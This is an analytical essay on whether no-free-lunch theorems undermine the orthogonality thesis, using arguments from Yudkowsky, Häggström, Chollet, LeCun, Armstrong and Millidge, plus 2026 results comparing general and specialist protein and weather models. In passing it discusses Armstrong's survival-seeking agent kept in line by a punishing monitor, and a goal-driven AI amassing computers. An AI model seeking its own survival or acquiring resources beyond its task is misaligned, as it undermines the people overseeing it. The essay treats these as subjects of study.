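Yudkowsky gives the best-known version of this argument in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on the website Arbital. He argues that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem can prohibit an intelligence from working at least that well. If the theorem showed that machines can't be intelligent, the same reasoning would show that human brains can't be either, since they are also physical systems. The theorem defines a search method only by which point it tries next, given the scores so far, so it applies whether neurons or transistors carry out the method.

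A critic could deny that machines can do what brains do. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that artificial general intelligence is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the systems that its builders would need to model. If so, people might be general-purpose agents even though machines never could be. But the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't support this distinction. When every function is equally likely, the next score is random however the searcher picks the next point, so even a mind that mathematics can't model would do no better than a simple machine when averaged over all functions.

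Yudkowsky accepts that some no-free-lunch results apply to our universe, such as the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. But unlike perpetual motion machines, which no one has ever seen, capable people are common.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples, protein folding, gives the critic a possible reply. Predicting a protein's lowest-energy shape is extremely hard in the worst case, yet cells fold proteins all the time. Yudkowsky explains that some proteins never reach their lowest-energy shape, and that organisms use the ones that fold reliably. People may seem good at pursuing goals for a similar reason. If they mostly take up goals they can make progress on and drop the others, their successes are a biased sample.

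A reader in the LessWrong thread on goal-completeness made a different version of the reply, arguing that if the theorem applied to general intelligence, people couldn't love elephants at one time and hate them later without a major change to their perceptual systems. The reader got the theorem slightly wrong, since it compares averages and doesn't limit how anyone can feel about elephants. But the example bears more directly on orthogonality than Yudkowsky's does. A poacher who becomes a game warden still knows how to follow tracks and where the herds drink, and now uses this knowledge to protect elephants. This person has made roughly the swap of objectives that the planner-plus-objective agent is supposed to allow.

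However, the swap involves only two goals, and both depend on facts about elephants. A critic can accept it without giving up any claim about the average over all goals.

### Dembski's argument against evolution

William Dembski had used the theorem in a similar way some years earlier, against Darwin's theory of natural selection, in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). Dembski is a leading proponent of intelligent design, the view that natural laws alone could not have produced complex creatures. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström reconstructs and attacks the argument in his 2005 paper *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, which *Biology and Philosophy* published in 2007.

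In the reconstruction, the candidate solutions are the roughly 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences no longer than the human genome, which has about three billion base pairs. A sequence's score is the fitness of the organism it would produce, or 0 if it would produce none. Häggström accepts that the odds against randomly picking a sequence for a large animal or plant are at least 10^1,000 to one, so blind search would never succeed in the lifetime of the universe.

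Dembski uses the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that evolution can't work without a designer. If the fitness function is drawn at random from all possible functions, mutation and selection can't be expected to do better than blind search. If it isn't, he says, an intelligent designer must have set it up to suit evolution.

Häggström rejects both halves. Under a uniform distribution over functions, the fitness of each sequence is drawn independently. Changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and would almost certainly produce no living creature. He remarks that we would all be dead, given how often human DNA mutates. In reality, most single-letter mutations in humans make no detectable difference to fitness, and similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which Häggström calls clustering.

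As for the second half, he points out that uniform distributions are modelling assumptions like any others, with no privileged status as descriptions of nature, and that they are only rarely good ones for physical or biological systems. Clustering does not require a designer, because similar causes tend to have similar effects.

The uniform average includes clustered functions but gives them practically no weight, and no amount of evidence changes that. Häggström uses a thought experiment to answer a defender of Dembski who could say that this average is still the fairest one when nobody knows the true function, because it includes the clustered functions too. Suppose biologists measured the fitness of a thousand pairs of neighbouring sequences, each pair far from all the others, and found that fitness was nearly equal within pairs but varied widely between them. Any scientist would conclude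 that the function was clustered. Someone who had started from the uniform distribution would still have to expect the rest of the function to be disordered.

This also applies to premise 3. A critic of orthogonality who calls the uniform average neutral must ignore every pattern an agent might find.

### Wolpert's reasons for rejecting it

Wolpert also rejected Dembski's use of the theorem, but for other reasons. In his review of *No Free Lunch* (2002), Wolpert complains that the book is "written in jello", too imprecise to be called right or wrong. Dembski never specifies the quantities that the theorems need, such as the search algorithm and the probabilities of the functions. Wolpert allows that if Dembski had shown that some biological search process worked better than all but a fraction 10^(−50) of the alternatives, biologists would have had a major mystery to explain.

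Wolpert also objects that evolution isn't a search of one fixed function. As each species changes, it alters the fitness functions of the others, and he mentions recent results suggesting that no-free-lunch theorems don't hold for such co-evolution. Häggström doubts that this helps, because it is easy to devise a no-free-lunch theorem for co-evolving species by letting fitness depend on which sequences other species already have. Such a theorem would be just as irrelevant to biology, because it would again assume a uniform distribution. If Häggström is right, a defender of orthogonality shouldn't rely on the fact that real agents face a changing world or other agents, because the weak point of the no-free-lunch objection in those cases is still the uniform distribution.

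Dembski responded that the theorems were only one instance of his main idea, which he calls displacement. He says evolutionary theorists merely shift the complexity that needs explaining from one place to another. An objector to orthogonality could similarly ask why the world happens to suit minds that generalize from experience. That question is reasonable and close to Hume's, but a capable paperclip maximizer needs the world to be regular, whatever explains its regularity.

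Evolution is a narrower counterexample than the human brain. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, so its success shows that even a process without foresight can do well on a suitable function, but not that it would do well on whatever function it was given. Shapira listed natural selection alongside humans as an example of a goal-complete optimizer, which seems too generous, since natural selection can't be given an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips.

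### Chollet's octopus

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the Keras neural network library, used the theorem in an essay against an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems. He said that general intelligence does not exist, because the theorem rules out beating random chance across all possible problems. Unlike the people Yudkowsky had accused of proving too much, Chollet accepted the consequence for humans. He wrote that humans are specialized in being human, just as octopuses are specialized in being octopuses, and he doubted that a newly created human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

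Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign". He also uses coin-flip prediction to show how one method can be more general than another, even though no method is best in every possible world.

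The least general of his predictors always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It does perfectly if that happens to be the coin's true bias, and can't adjust if it isn't. The next uses Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

of being heads. This rule starts at 1/2 and gradually learns the bias of any coin. A human is more general still, and can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads each time. At the top is Solomonoff induction, an incomputable method of prediction based on the universal distribution. It can learn any pattern with a program much shorter than the data.

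Laplace's rule loses little accuracy by being more general. For a particular sequence of 100 flips with 73 heads, the fixed predictor's probability is about nine times as high as that of Laplace's rule. For a sequence with seven heads, Laplace's rule gives a probability more than 10^41 times as high as the fixed predictor does.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies. Someone who always says 50-50 gives every sequence of 100 flips the same probability, and Laplace's rule does worse than that on about 96 percent of all possible sequences. But it never does worse by more than a factor of about eight, which happens when the flips split evenly. On 100 heads in a row, it does better by a factor of about 10^28. Laplace's rule loses a little on many patternless sequences and gains a lot on a few regular ones, so it does much better overall in a world where regular sequences are common.

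Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that intelligence makes sense only relative to some class of problems, but they disagree about how wide a class human intelligence covers. Yudkowsky says that humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon, although none of our ancestors needed to. The Moon has enough in common with the Earth that we can still learn from experience there. Human intelligence would fail completely in a universe where each new measurement of the electron's charge was unrelated to the last.

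On the octopus's body, Yudkowsky says the part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as the predictor stuck at 0.73, or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 0.73 but can unlearn it. He doesn't think it matters much which is true, since people could learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, just as they learn to drive cars and fly planes.

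Yudkowsky's ladder answers Chollet's claim that the theorem rules out one intelligence being more general than another. It doesn't show that a general searcher would do well on needle functions, because the coin example concerns prediction, and simplicity helps much less with a search for a single hidden point, as the last section showed.

### General or universal intelligence

LeCun took Chollet's side. According to *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, he told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that human intelligence is "quite specialized" and that "artificial general intelligence" is therefore a misnomer. On the podcast that started his public dispute with Hassabis in December 2025, his main example was chess. He said humans are terrible at it because they don't have the memory to explore a broad tree of possible moves.

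Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". According to The Decoder, he means by generality that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and AI foundation models to be approximate Turing machines. He found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

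Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, replied in February 2026. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean adapting to any computable task given time and resources. They deny confusing the two and claim that "humans are not capable of either of these things". Even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they think is far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. They argue that we feel general because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

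Hassabis's theoretical definition is weaker than it sounds. With unlimited time, memory and data, a clerk could learn any finite function by writing down the answer to every question. Learning also requires finding the right program from limited evidence, which the ability to run any program doesn't guarantee. By the learning version of the theorem, even a Turing-complete learner needs an inductive bias to find that program.

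But Goldfeder and colleagues' fraction isn't very informative either. Almost all functions are too big for any physical system to store, even a computer the size of a galaxy. If that makes people specialized, then every physical system is specialized, and the word doesn't distinguish a human from an octopus.

The chess example uses a different standard from the theorem's. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player ever, is good only by human standards, because it isn't particularly hard to write a program that beats him. That may be so, but the theorem compares search methods with random search, and Carlsen would easily beat an opponent who chose legal moves at random. If anything, the example suggests that human ability is far below the limit of what is possible, which is what people who worry about superintelligence believe.

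Goldfeder and colleagues' best argument is that calling human intelligence general is circular. People call it general because it can master medicine, mathematics or plumbing, but these are all things that humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues think evolution made us good at adapting to tasks that mattered for survival, and that we can't adapt well to many tasks outside that range. Echolocation is one of their examples of something that other animals do much better.

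This is the biased-sample worry again. It is fair, but it is hard to say what the evolved range includes. Our ancestors had no need to design aircraft or study prime numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues could say that these activities draw on evolved abilities such as planning and spatial reasoning, which they do count among human skills. But if the range includes everything people can do by combining such abilities and building tools, it is very wide. For example, people have built sonar to locate objects by echo, though they did not evolve to hunt that way.

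Readers had already noticed that LeCun's position on AI is less restrictive than his slogan. In the discussion of *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, one reader points out that LeCun denies there is any such thing as AGI but expects machines to surpass humans in every domain where humans are intelligent, which most people would call AGI. Another says that humans can learn "anything not everything". A person could have become a surgeon, a cellist or a tax lawyer, but nobody has time to master every profession.

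The dispute continued through 2026. A Forbes article welcomed Goldfeder and colleagues' proposal as a much-needed change of direction for the industry. In May, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, Hassabis said that AGI was possible within five years, while LeCun maintained that current AI isn't intelligent. Chollet's evidence from 2017 is now outdated. He cited AI systems that could only play Go or classify images, but in the same Decoder article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, describes systems that are strong at both code and mathematics and whose reasoning keeps getting more general.

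### If humans really are specialized

Even if LeCun's side is right about humans, this would barely weaken the orthogonality thesis. Goldfeder and colleagues propose a new aim for the field, superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't.

A paperclip maximizer would need to be good at metallurgy, logistics, finance and persuasion. People do all of these, so a system that met the definition could learn to do them better than any person. The definition doesn't specify what the system would use those skills for. It does limit the tasks outside the human range to ones with "utility", a term it leaves undefined, to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless tasks. Turning the planet into paperclips may be useless, but a system could pursue that goal using only ordinary, useful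 skills such as steelmaking.

The thesis would not cover goals that require a skill no feasible system could learn, such as predicting the output of a secure encryption program without its key, because no agent would be good at pursuing them. It would still cover more or less any final goal that an agent can pursue with learnable skills. This is narrower than Bostrom's literal wording, but it includes the goals in the usual arguments about AI risk.

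The concession also weakens premise 3, according to which a general-purpose agent would have to beat random search on the uniform average. People are a counterexample in the ordinary sense of "general-purpose", because they pursue many different goals but don't beat that average. A critic can save the premise by defining the term so strictly that people don't qualify, as Chollet and LeCun do with "general intelligence". But under premise 4, orthogonality needs such an agent, so the critic would then have to explain why a thesis about capable agents needs one more general than any human. AISafety.info makes much the same point about AGI, which is that a system wouldn't need the kind of generality the theorems forbid in order to exceed human abilities across the board.

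### Beyond the human range

Human intelligence exists, so at least that much intelligence is possible. In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, Byrnes extends this argument by treating the world's whole research community as a single AI that produces original scientific papers every few minutes in every field. Such a system already exists, so the theorem can't rule it out. Nor would the theorem rule out the same system if everyone in it thought a thousand times faster, could copy themselves at will, or could call on a large number of people as capable as John von Neumann. Byrnes sees no reason to think that even this system would be near the limit of what is possible.

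He is right about the theorem, which doesn't count computing time. But extra speed and copies make a system better at what people can already do. A thousand copies of von Neumann would all have his blind spots, so speed and copying don't show that a system could pursue goals outside the human range.

Games are some evidence that humans can pursue a wide range of goals. Checkmate is an invented goal that meant nothing to our ancestors, yet millions of people have learned to pursue it skilfully. But this sample is biased too, because people invent games that people can learn and enjoy. A fairer test would use goals chosen without considering whether humans could pursue them.

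Human success also doesn't show that human methods are close to the best available. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) considers the objection that, because the theorem rules out a universally superior search strategy, our present approach to science might be inefficient on some problems and still efficient overall. The paper replies that natural law gives real scientific problems a structure, so some strategies are better than others, and there is no reason to assume that the historical one is among them. The regularity that makes human science possible could therefore also allow machines to do science much better.

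*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the existing theorems uninteresting, because nobody needs an intelligence that performs well in all environments when almost all would do. But it raises the possibility that some more restrictive theorem is true, and that generalizing intelligence may simply be very hard. None of these replies excludes that possibility. Institutions, and people working with computers, are more general than individuals, but they still have blind spots. The problems usually blamed for these, such as bad incentives and clumsy interfaces, might be symptoms of a deeper limit.

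A limit of this kind would matter to anyone hoping to build one system that could do everything. It would count against the orthogonality thesis only if the thesis required such a system, or if the limit constrained agents with some final goals more than equally intelligent agents with other goals.

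## One capable agent for each goal, or one agent for every goal

Premise 4 of the objection is that the orthogonality thesis requires a general-purpose agent, one that could pursue any goal it was given. Bostrom's wording is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This doesn't mention a general-purpose agent, so a critic has to show that the thesis requires one.

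### Keys and master keys

Every door in a hotel has a key that opens it, but it doesn't follow that the hotel has a master key. The same gap separates "for every goal there is a capable agent" from "there is an agent that is capable at every goal". Logicians write the difference as a change in the order of two symbols, where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is":

∀ goal ∃ agent: the agent is good at pursuing the goal (a key for each door)

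∃ agent ∀ goal: the agent is good at pursuing the goal (a master key)

A master key guarantees a key for each door, but not the other way round.

Yudkowsky says the orthogonality thesis claims only that, for each goal, at least one suitable agent exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. He doesn't mean it to be true of every design. For example, AIXI-tl, a computable relative of AIXI, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so it would be hard to make it want large diamonds out in the world. That is a limit on AIXI-tl, and some other design might want diamonds. Armstrong also treats the thesis as a claim about which agents can exist, and doesn't try to show that one agent's intelligence and goals could vary freely over time.

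The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single method that does well on every function, but it allows each function to have a method that does well on it. In the earlier example with three points and eight functions, seven of the functions contain a 1. For each of those seven, at least one of three methods, each starting at a different point, finds a 1 on its first try. On the eighth function, 0 0 0, every score is the top score, so any start will do. In general, |X| methods are enough to give every possible function, however patternless, a method that tries that function's best point first. None of these methods beats random search on average over all functions.

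Premise 4 therefore misstates Bostrom's thesis. A critic can still object to the usual argument for the thesis, which keeps one planner and swaps its goal. A planner that works with any goal looks a lot like one capable agent for every goal. Shapira's goal-completeness is explicitly a claim about such an agent, so it was fair for the LessWrong commenter to target it. If no such planner could exist, the orthogonality thesis might still be true, but it would lose its most direct argument.

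But the planner in that construction reads its goal, so it isn't one of the methods that the theorem compares. The rule "read the number you want and dial it" works for all million goals about a safe's dial. The construction also doesn't need one planner that does well with every goal, because a defender of the orthogonality thesis could use a different planner for the goals that the first handled badly.

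### A lucky first guess

For any given function, it is easy to find a method that starts at the best point. A machine that dials 271828 on every safe will open one in a million on the first try, but that doesn't make it a skilled safe-breaker. If the orthogonality thesis meant only that for each goal, some sequence of actions happens to achieve it, the thesis would be true but uninteresting.

Armstrong sets a higher standard. He says an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume it wants ice cream. He calls an agent intelligent if it can achieve its goals effectively in general situations. The dialling machine fails both tests, because it keeps dialling 271828 after someone changes the combination.

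So the thesis needs, for every goal, an agent that can achieve it in most of the situations the agent is likely to meet. The agent must cope with many situations, but not with many final goals. To do this it relies on regularities in the world, which are equally useful to an agent that wants to cure malaria and one that wants paperclips.

In an earlier draft of his paper, Armstrong describes a way to give a capable agent a new goal without a separate planner. People walk dogs, solve equations and put sharks into tanks for the sake of something else. Someone with a gun to their head will pursue almost any goal the gunman chooses, without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining the roles of the gunman and the person threatened in one machine. One part is highly capable and wants above all to survive. The other is a simple monitor that measures progress toward some goal and punishes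 the capable part when there isn't enough. The machine as a whole then pursues the monitor's goal.

This works only if the capable part can find out what the monitor's goal is, as a gunman's victim finds out what to do by being told. A monitor that only handed out punishments would be a black box, and the theorem would apply to the capable part's search for actions that avoid them. If the monitor's goal were a needle function, it would punish nearly every attempt, and the punishments would give almost no information about the goal. The monitor therefore has to describe its goal, or the goal has to reward partial success.

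### Weak and strong orthogonality

Yudkowsky distinguishes two strengths of the thesis with a story about aliens who offer a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make lots of paperclips. According to weak orthogonality, since making paperclips is tractable, some possible agent makes them because it wants to. Strong orthogonality adds that this agent needn't be twisted, complicated or inefficient, and that having a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. He summarizes this as agents being "as tractable as their goals".

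One way to make the strong form more exact is to count program length. The program for an agent with a given level of intelligence and a given goal would then be about as long as a program for the intelligence, plus a description of the goal, plus a fixed amount of code to join them.

The tractability clause makes an exception for agents with hopeless goals. Yudkowsky's example uses SHA-512, a standard program that turns any file into a string of 512 bits, called a hash. It is designed so that the slightest change to the file scrambles the whole hash. He imagines an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe, written out as data, to be 0 as often as possible. We couldn't work out how to do that however much the aliens paid. Even for an ordinary file, no published method does much better than trying one version after another, which would take about 2^512 attempts,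 or 10^154, with no near misses to learn from. This is another simple goal that is very hard to achieve.

Armstrong's restriction is different. He limits the thesis to goals of "feasible complexity", meaning goals that an agent can store and consult. Besides the goal that fills five planets, he excludes one that takes the agent twenty years to check every time. The two limits rule out different goals:

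| Goal | Can an agent hold and consult it? | Can an agent work out how to achieve it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As many paperclips as possible | Yes | Yes |
| A file whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros | Yes, it is short and quick to check | Not by any published method |
| Whatever a patternless table over 300 yes-or-no features marks as acceptable | No, the table is too big | No, but random actions would satisfy it about half the time |

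Armstrong even allows logically impossible goals, such as disproving a basic rule of classical logic from within classical logic. An intelligent agent with that goal would soon realize that it had to prove classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. Yudkowsky excludes impossible goals, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, but he is asking how well an agent can achieve a goal, while Armstrong is asking whether an agent can have it.

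Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, so a goal's difficulty may matter less than it seems. A mathematician who spends a career trying to prove a false conjecture can still be brilliant. An agent with a hopeless goal could also be dangerous. If it wanted a file with an all-zero hash, it would have reason to keep collecting computers, since each one would allow more attempts.

### Whether the clause empties the thesis

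The tractability clause would make the orthogonality thesis a tautology if "tractable" meant that some agent with the goal could achieve it. It would then mean only that agents can be good at any goal that agents can be good at. Yudkowsky avoids this by measuring tractability with an agent that has some other final goal. In his story, people make paperclips only to get the aliens' money. In this example, strong orthogonality is the claim that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as the people hired to do it.

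That claim could be false. Perhaps the devoted agent would need a blind spot to keep it from noticing that paperclips are pointless, and the blind spot would make it less intelligent than the hired one. Or perhaps an agent with no curiosity would make a poor scientist. Yudkowsky answers that an agent that understands how research leads to more paperclips will do the research even without curiosity. If someone can see that a more curious agent would make more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximizer can see it too and act accordingly.

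He also limits "tractable" to the problem of finding actions that lead to the desired outcomes, so defenders can't use the word to hide other difficulties. If agents with a certain goal had special trouble ensuring they would keep it after rewriting their own code, that would count against the thesis. He reports, with a caveat that he may be misquoting, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to something like this. Perhaps only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful AI systems, for example because a system that retrains itself can properly supervise only goals about its own sense data. Human-friendly goals might be among the unstable ones, so this failure of orthogonality would be bad news.

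The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't help decide any of this. Wolpert and Macready's formula for performance has one term for the world and one for the search method, but none for why an agent wants a high score. Whatever the function, a searcher hired to maximize it and a searcher that cares about maximizing it will get the same scores if they try the same points in the same order. Any difference between them must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as what happens when an agent reflects on its goal.

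The clause does weaken the thesis, because it leaves open how many goals are tractable. If nearly all goals were like the one about the hash, strong orthogonality could be true and still apply to very few goals. However, the aliens' test is for one goal at a time, and the goals in arguments about AI risk pass it. People could make more paperclips or calculate more digits of pi if someone paid them enough.

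Armstrong's fallback claim, for agents that people could build, is that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* points out that this reads most naturally as a claim about probability, that a highly intelligent agent is almost equally likely to have any set of motivations. Armstrong probably meant only that very few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible. The difference matters because a claim about probability needs some way of weighting goals, and equal weights are no better justified for the thesis than for premise 3.

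### The price of separating planner from goal

Some critics accept that a capable agent could exist for each goal but think that flexible agents require too much computation. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues this in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). An agent that plans from scratch before every action needs enormous computation, so practical systems often learn a policy, a direct rule for what to do in each situation. Training the policy takes a lot of computation, but each later decision takes little.

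A policy is less flexible than a planner. A policy learned for reward A may be useless for reward B, because the agent never worked out what its actions would do for B. The agent may also lack the knowledge it needs for B, since a system that learns only from reward A tends to ignore facts that don't affect A, and changing its goal later can't recover them. An agent that keeps its knowledge separate from its goal has to store information that is useless for its present goal but might serve another.

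Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a range of designs, and that nobody should treat it as the default or ideal. How fast the penalty grows with generality will help determine whether the future contains one general AI, several, or a great many small specialists.

Much of this is convincing as engineering. However, Millidge uses "orthogonality" to mean how easily someone could replace a single agent's goal, and Bostrom's thesis doesn't require that to be easy. An agent that learned a policy for making paperclips would still be a capable paperclip maker even if its goal and skills couldn't be separated. If specialization makes agents easier to build, that applies to this agent too. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Orthogonality is expensive* says that the case for danger needs only a very weak form of orthogonality. That is right, but the commenter also says that dangerous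 AI would be the default, which is a claim about likelihood and needs its own argument.

Millidge also presents the loss of performance from generality as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The four functions whose scores never fall from left to right are 0 0 0, 0 0 1, 0 1 1 and 1 1 1. A method that starts at the right finds a 1 on its first try whenever there is one. A method that goes from left to right needs three tries on 0 0 1, two on 0 1 1 and one on 1 1 1. Starting at the right is at least as good on all four functions and better on two. A specialist in any one of these functions couldn't do better, so a method can be general within this set without losing performance on any function in it.

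The theorem implies that starting at the right does worse on other functions, such as 1 0 0, but this doesn't matter if those functions never come up. One method may or may not be best for every goal in a set with a common structure. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies only when the set of functions is closed under permutation or their probabilities have the same symmetry.

The theorem also counts only evaluations, whereas Millidge's argument is about computation, memory and training. Any proven penalty for generality has to come from a different result. For example, Ridel and Cohen found an extra factor for agents that explore a world before learning their goal. That factor doesn't apply to an agent that has had the same goal from the start.

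### Dividing a finite budget

Goldfeder and colleagues argue separately that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each.

This would be correct if every task needed its own share of a system's energy. A system could give half its energy to one task, a quarter to the next and so on, but all except a few tasks would still get next to nothing. But tasks can often share resources. A pocket calculator can do far more sums than anyone could list because it has one short procedure for addition, and it uses energy only on the sums that someone enters. The argument is therefore strong for tasks that have nothing in common, but it fails for tasks as similar as sums.

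Goldfeder and colleagues agree that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. Otherwise, the tasks may compete for space in the network or pull its weights in opposite directions, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues also point to planning, where even standard simplified versions of the problem are intractable in the worst case. An agent that faces fewer kinds of environment and goal can exploit their structure and avoid those cases. This argument is better than the one from the theorem because it is about computing time.

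A weaker version of the finite-budget argument is hard to deny. For a given task and budget, the best possible specialist is at least as good as the best generalist, because the generalist is also a candidate for that task. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, accepts roughly this claim but objects that people who cite the theorem never say how much better the specialist is. It could be a thousand times better or no better at all.

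### Bundling the specialists

The same post suggests getting around the trade-off by increasing the budget and combining all the specialized algorithms into one. Someone could then use the larger budget to build an even better specialist, but the gains eventually run out because no algorithm can be more than 100 percent accurate at arithmetic or at predicting a protein's structure.

A bundle of a hundred programs of ten gigabytes each needs a terabyte of storage, but it doesn't need a hundred times as much computation per task if it runs only the program each task needs. Many large language models do something similar by sending each piece of text through only part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues see these models as evidence that specialization works better, but a defender of general systems can equally cite them as evidence that one system can contain many specialists.

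A bundle also has to choose the right specialist, which may be easy if it can read the task. Otherwise it has to give its specialists turns, and with n specialists it may need n times as many evaluations as the best of them would have needed alone. For example, if a million safe-openers each start with a different combination, then for every possible safe, one of them would open it on the first try. But a bundle that doesn't know which one to use has to go through the combinations one after another, as a beginner would, so bundling is consistent with the theorem.

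A reader of the post raises another problem. A chess program can save computation by containing a table of good opening moves. Somebody had to work out those moves beforehand, and a general program could do the same work once it learned the rules of chess. But no program can contain such tables for all possible games, because there are too many. The author replies that earlier computation is just another resource. This is true, and it means that the general program will be slower at a new game until it has done the work. With preparation, a bundle can therefore cover many goals well, but not all of them.

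### General and specialized systems in 2026

Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to do as well on proteins as a specialist, unless it recreates specialization internally, for example in dedicated modules. Recent work has begun to test this prediction, and general language models made rapid progress with proteins in 2026.

In November, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the figures in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). In the laboratory, 35 of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs (10.9 percent) bound to their targets. The paper that introduced RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, had reported 19 percent, though in a different experiment. Specialized models also supplied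 the amino acid sequences for OpenAI's designs and helped choose which ones to test. On a computational benchmark for designing proteins around a given feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal model scored well above it, with 43.7 percent of its designs meeting the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent for RFdiffusion.

Anthropic's Claude had achieved higher laboratory success rates in August by using a large collection of specialized models that protein designers already use. *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* (Horsman, 2026) reports that it produced working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with roughly 22 to 35 percent of designs succeeding. As the general system, Claude chose which specialized model to use and when, guided by instructions of about 30,000 tokens on how to run such a project. The main run took 12,500 hours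 of computing on H100 chips, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost at least another $100,000.

General models can also beat specialists at the specialists' own task. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, showed language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins and asked for the next amino acid. He then subtracted each model's accuracy on shuffled copies to isolate its knowledge of the real sequences. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 45 points, while the best open model trained only on proteins scored 32.5. OpenAI's and Google's general models scored close to zero, including two versions of GPT-6.2, the model family behind OpenAI's protein designs. Tu concludes that the latest Claude models learned from protein sequences on a large scale. Their generality didn't prevent them from acquiring this ability, although generality alone wasn't enough to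 produce it.

Other tests are less favourable to general models. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) describes a benchmark of 276 tasks in which thirteen general models ranked variants of a protein. The best outperformed most predictors that use only the sequence, but scored below the leading specialist. In *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known proteins, and much worse when they couldn't. They were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Ouyang disputes that general models have made specialists obsolete in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, and attributes the general models' success at folding to memory.

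The most direct evidence about what is lost by combining abilities comes from two groups that taught an existing language model to fold proteins. *Calpha* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) connected a language model to a specialized component that builds the three-dimensional structure. The combined system could fold proteins, but it lost some accuracy on part of a general knowledge test and did worse than comparison models on long proteins. This looks like the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues describe. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) reports that its chat model folds about as accurately as comparable dedicated models. Learning to fold also organized the model's internal states around what proteins do, and the model set new records at predicting their functions. So the same kind of combination can cause interference or help, and it isn't yet clear what determines which happens.

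Breadth within science can help too. In *Speaking the Language of Science* (2026), a model trained on many kinds of scientific data beat specialized methods at editing proteins after a small amount of further training. The format of that task was not part of its original training. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) found that 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent on questions about experimental evidence, compared with 25.0 percent for four science-specialized models. It warns that the models differed in size and training, so the gap may have little to do with specialization.

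That warning applies to nearly all these comparisons. Claude Fable 5.2 presumably cost far more to train than the three-billion-parameter protein model it beat. The finite-budget argument is about equal budgets, so victories by larger general models don't refute it. They do show that companies can often afford the extra cost of generality.

Hurricane forecasting is the usual example on the other side. A Google DeepMind model that forecasts only weather now predicts hurricane tracks more accurately than any other source. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry 2026) reports that the model beat the US National Hurricane Center's track forecasts by as much as 30 percent five days ahead in the 2026 season up to early September. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros 2026) reports that in October the model correctly predicted from the start that Hurricane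 Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models first pointed toward Louisiana.

Google DeepMind's weather model is a specialist compared with a chatbot, but among weather models it is a generalist that beats specialists. *WeatherNext 3* presents the latest version as a model of the whole world's weather, and Lowry reports that it has also done well at predicting storm strength against physics models built specifically for hurricanes. The European forecasting centre's AI weather model predicted storm strength less accurately than simply assuming typical conditions, until the centre added a small correction that cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 season. The best forecasts of storm strength in 2026 came from a system that combines several leading models and corrects their biases as it goes.

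### Many skills for one goal

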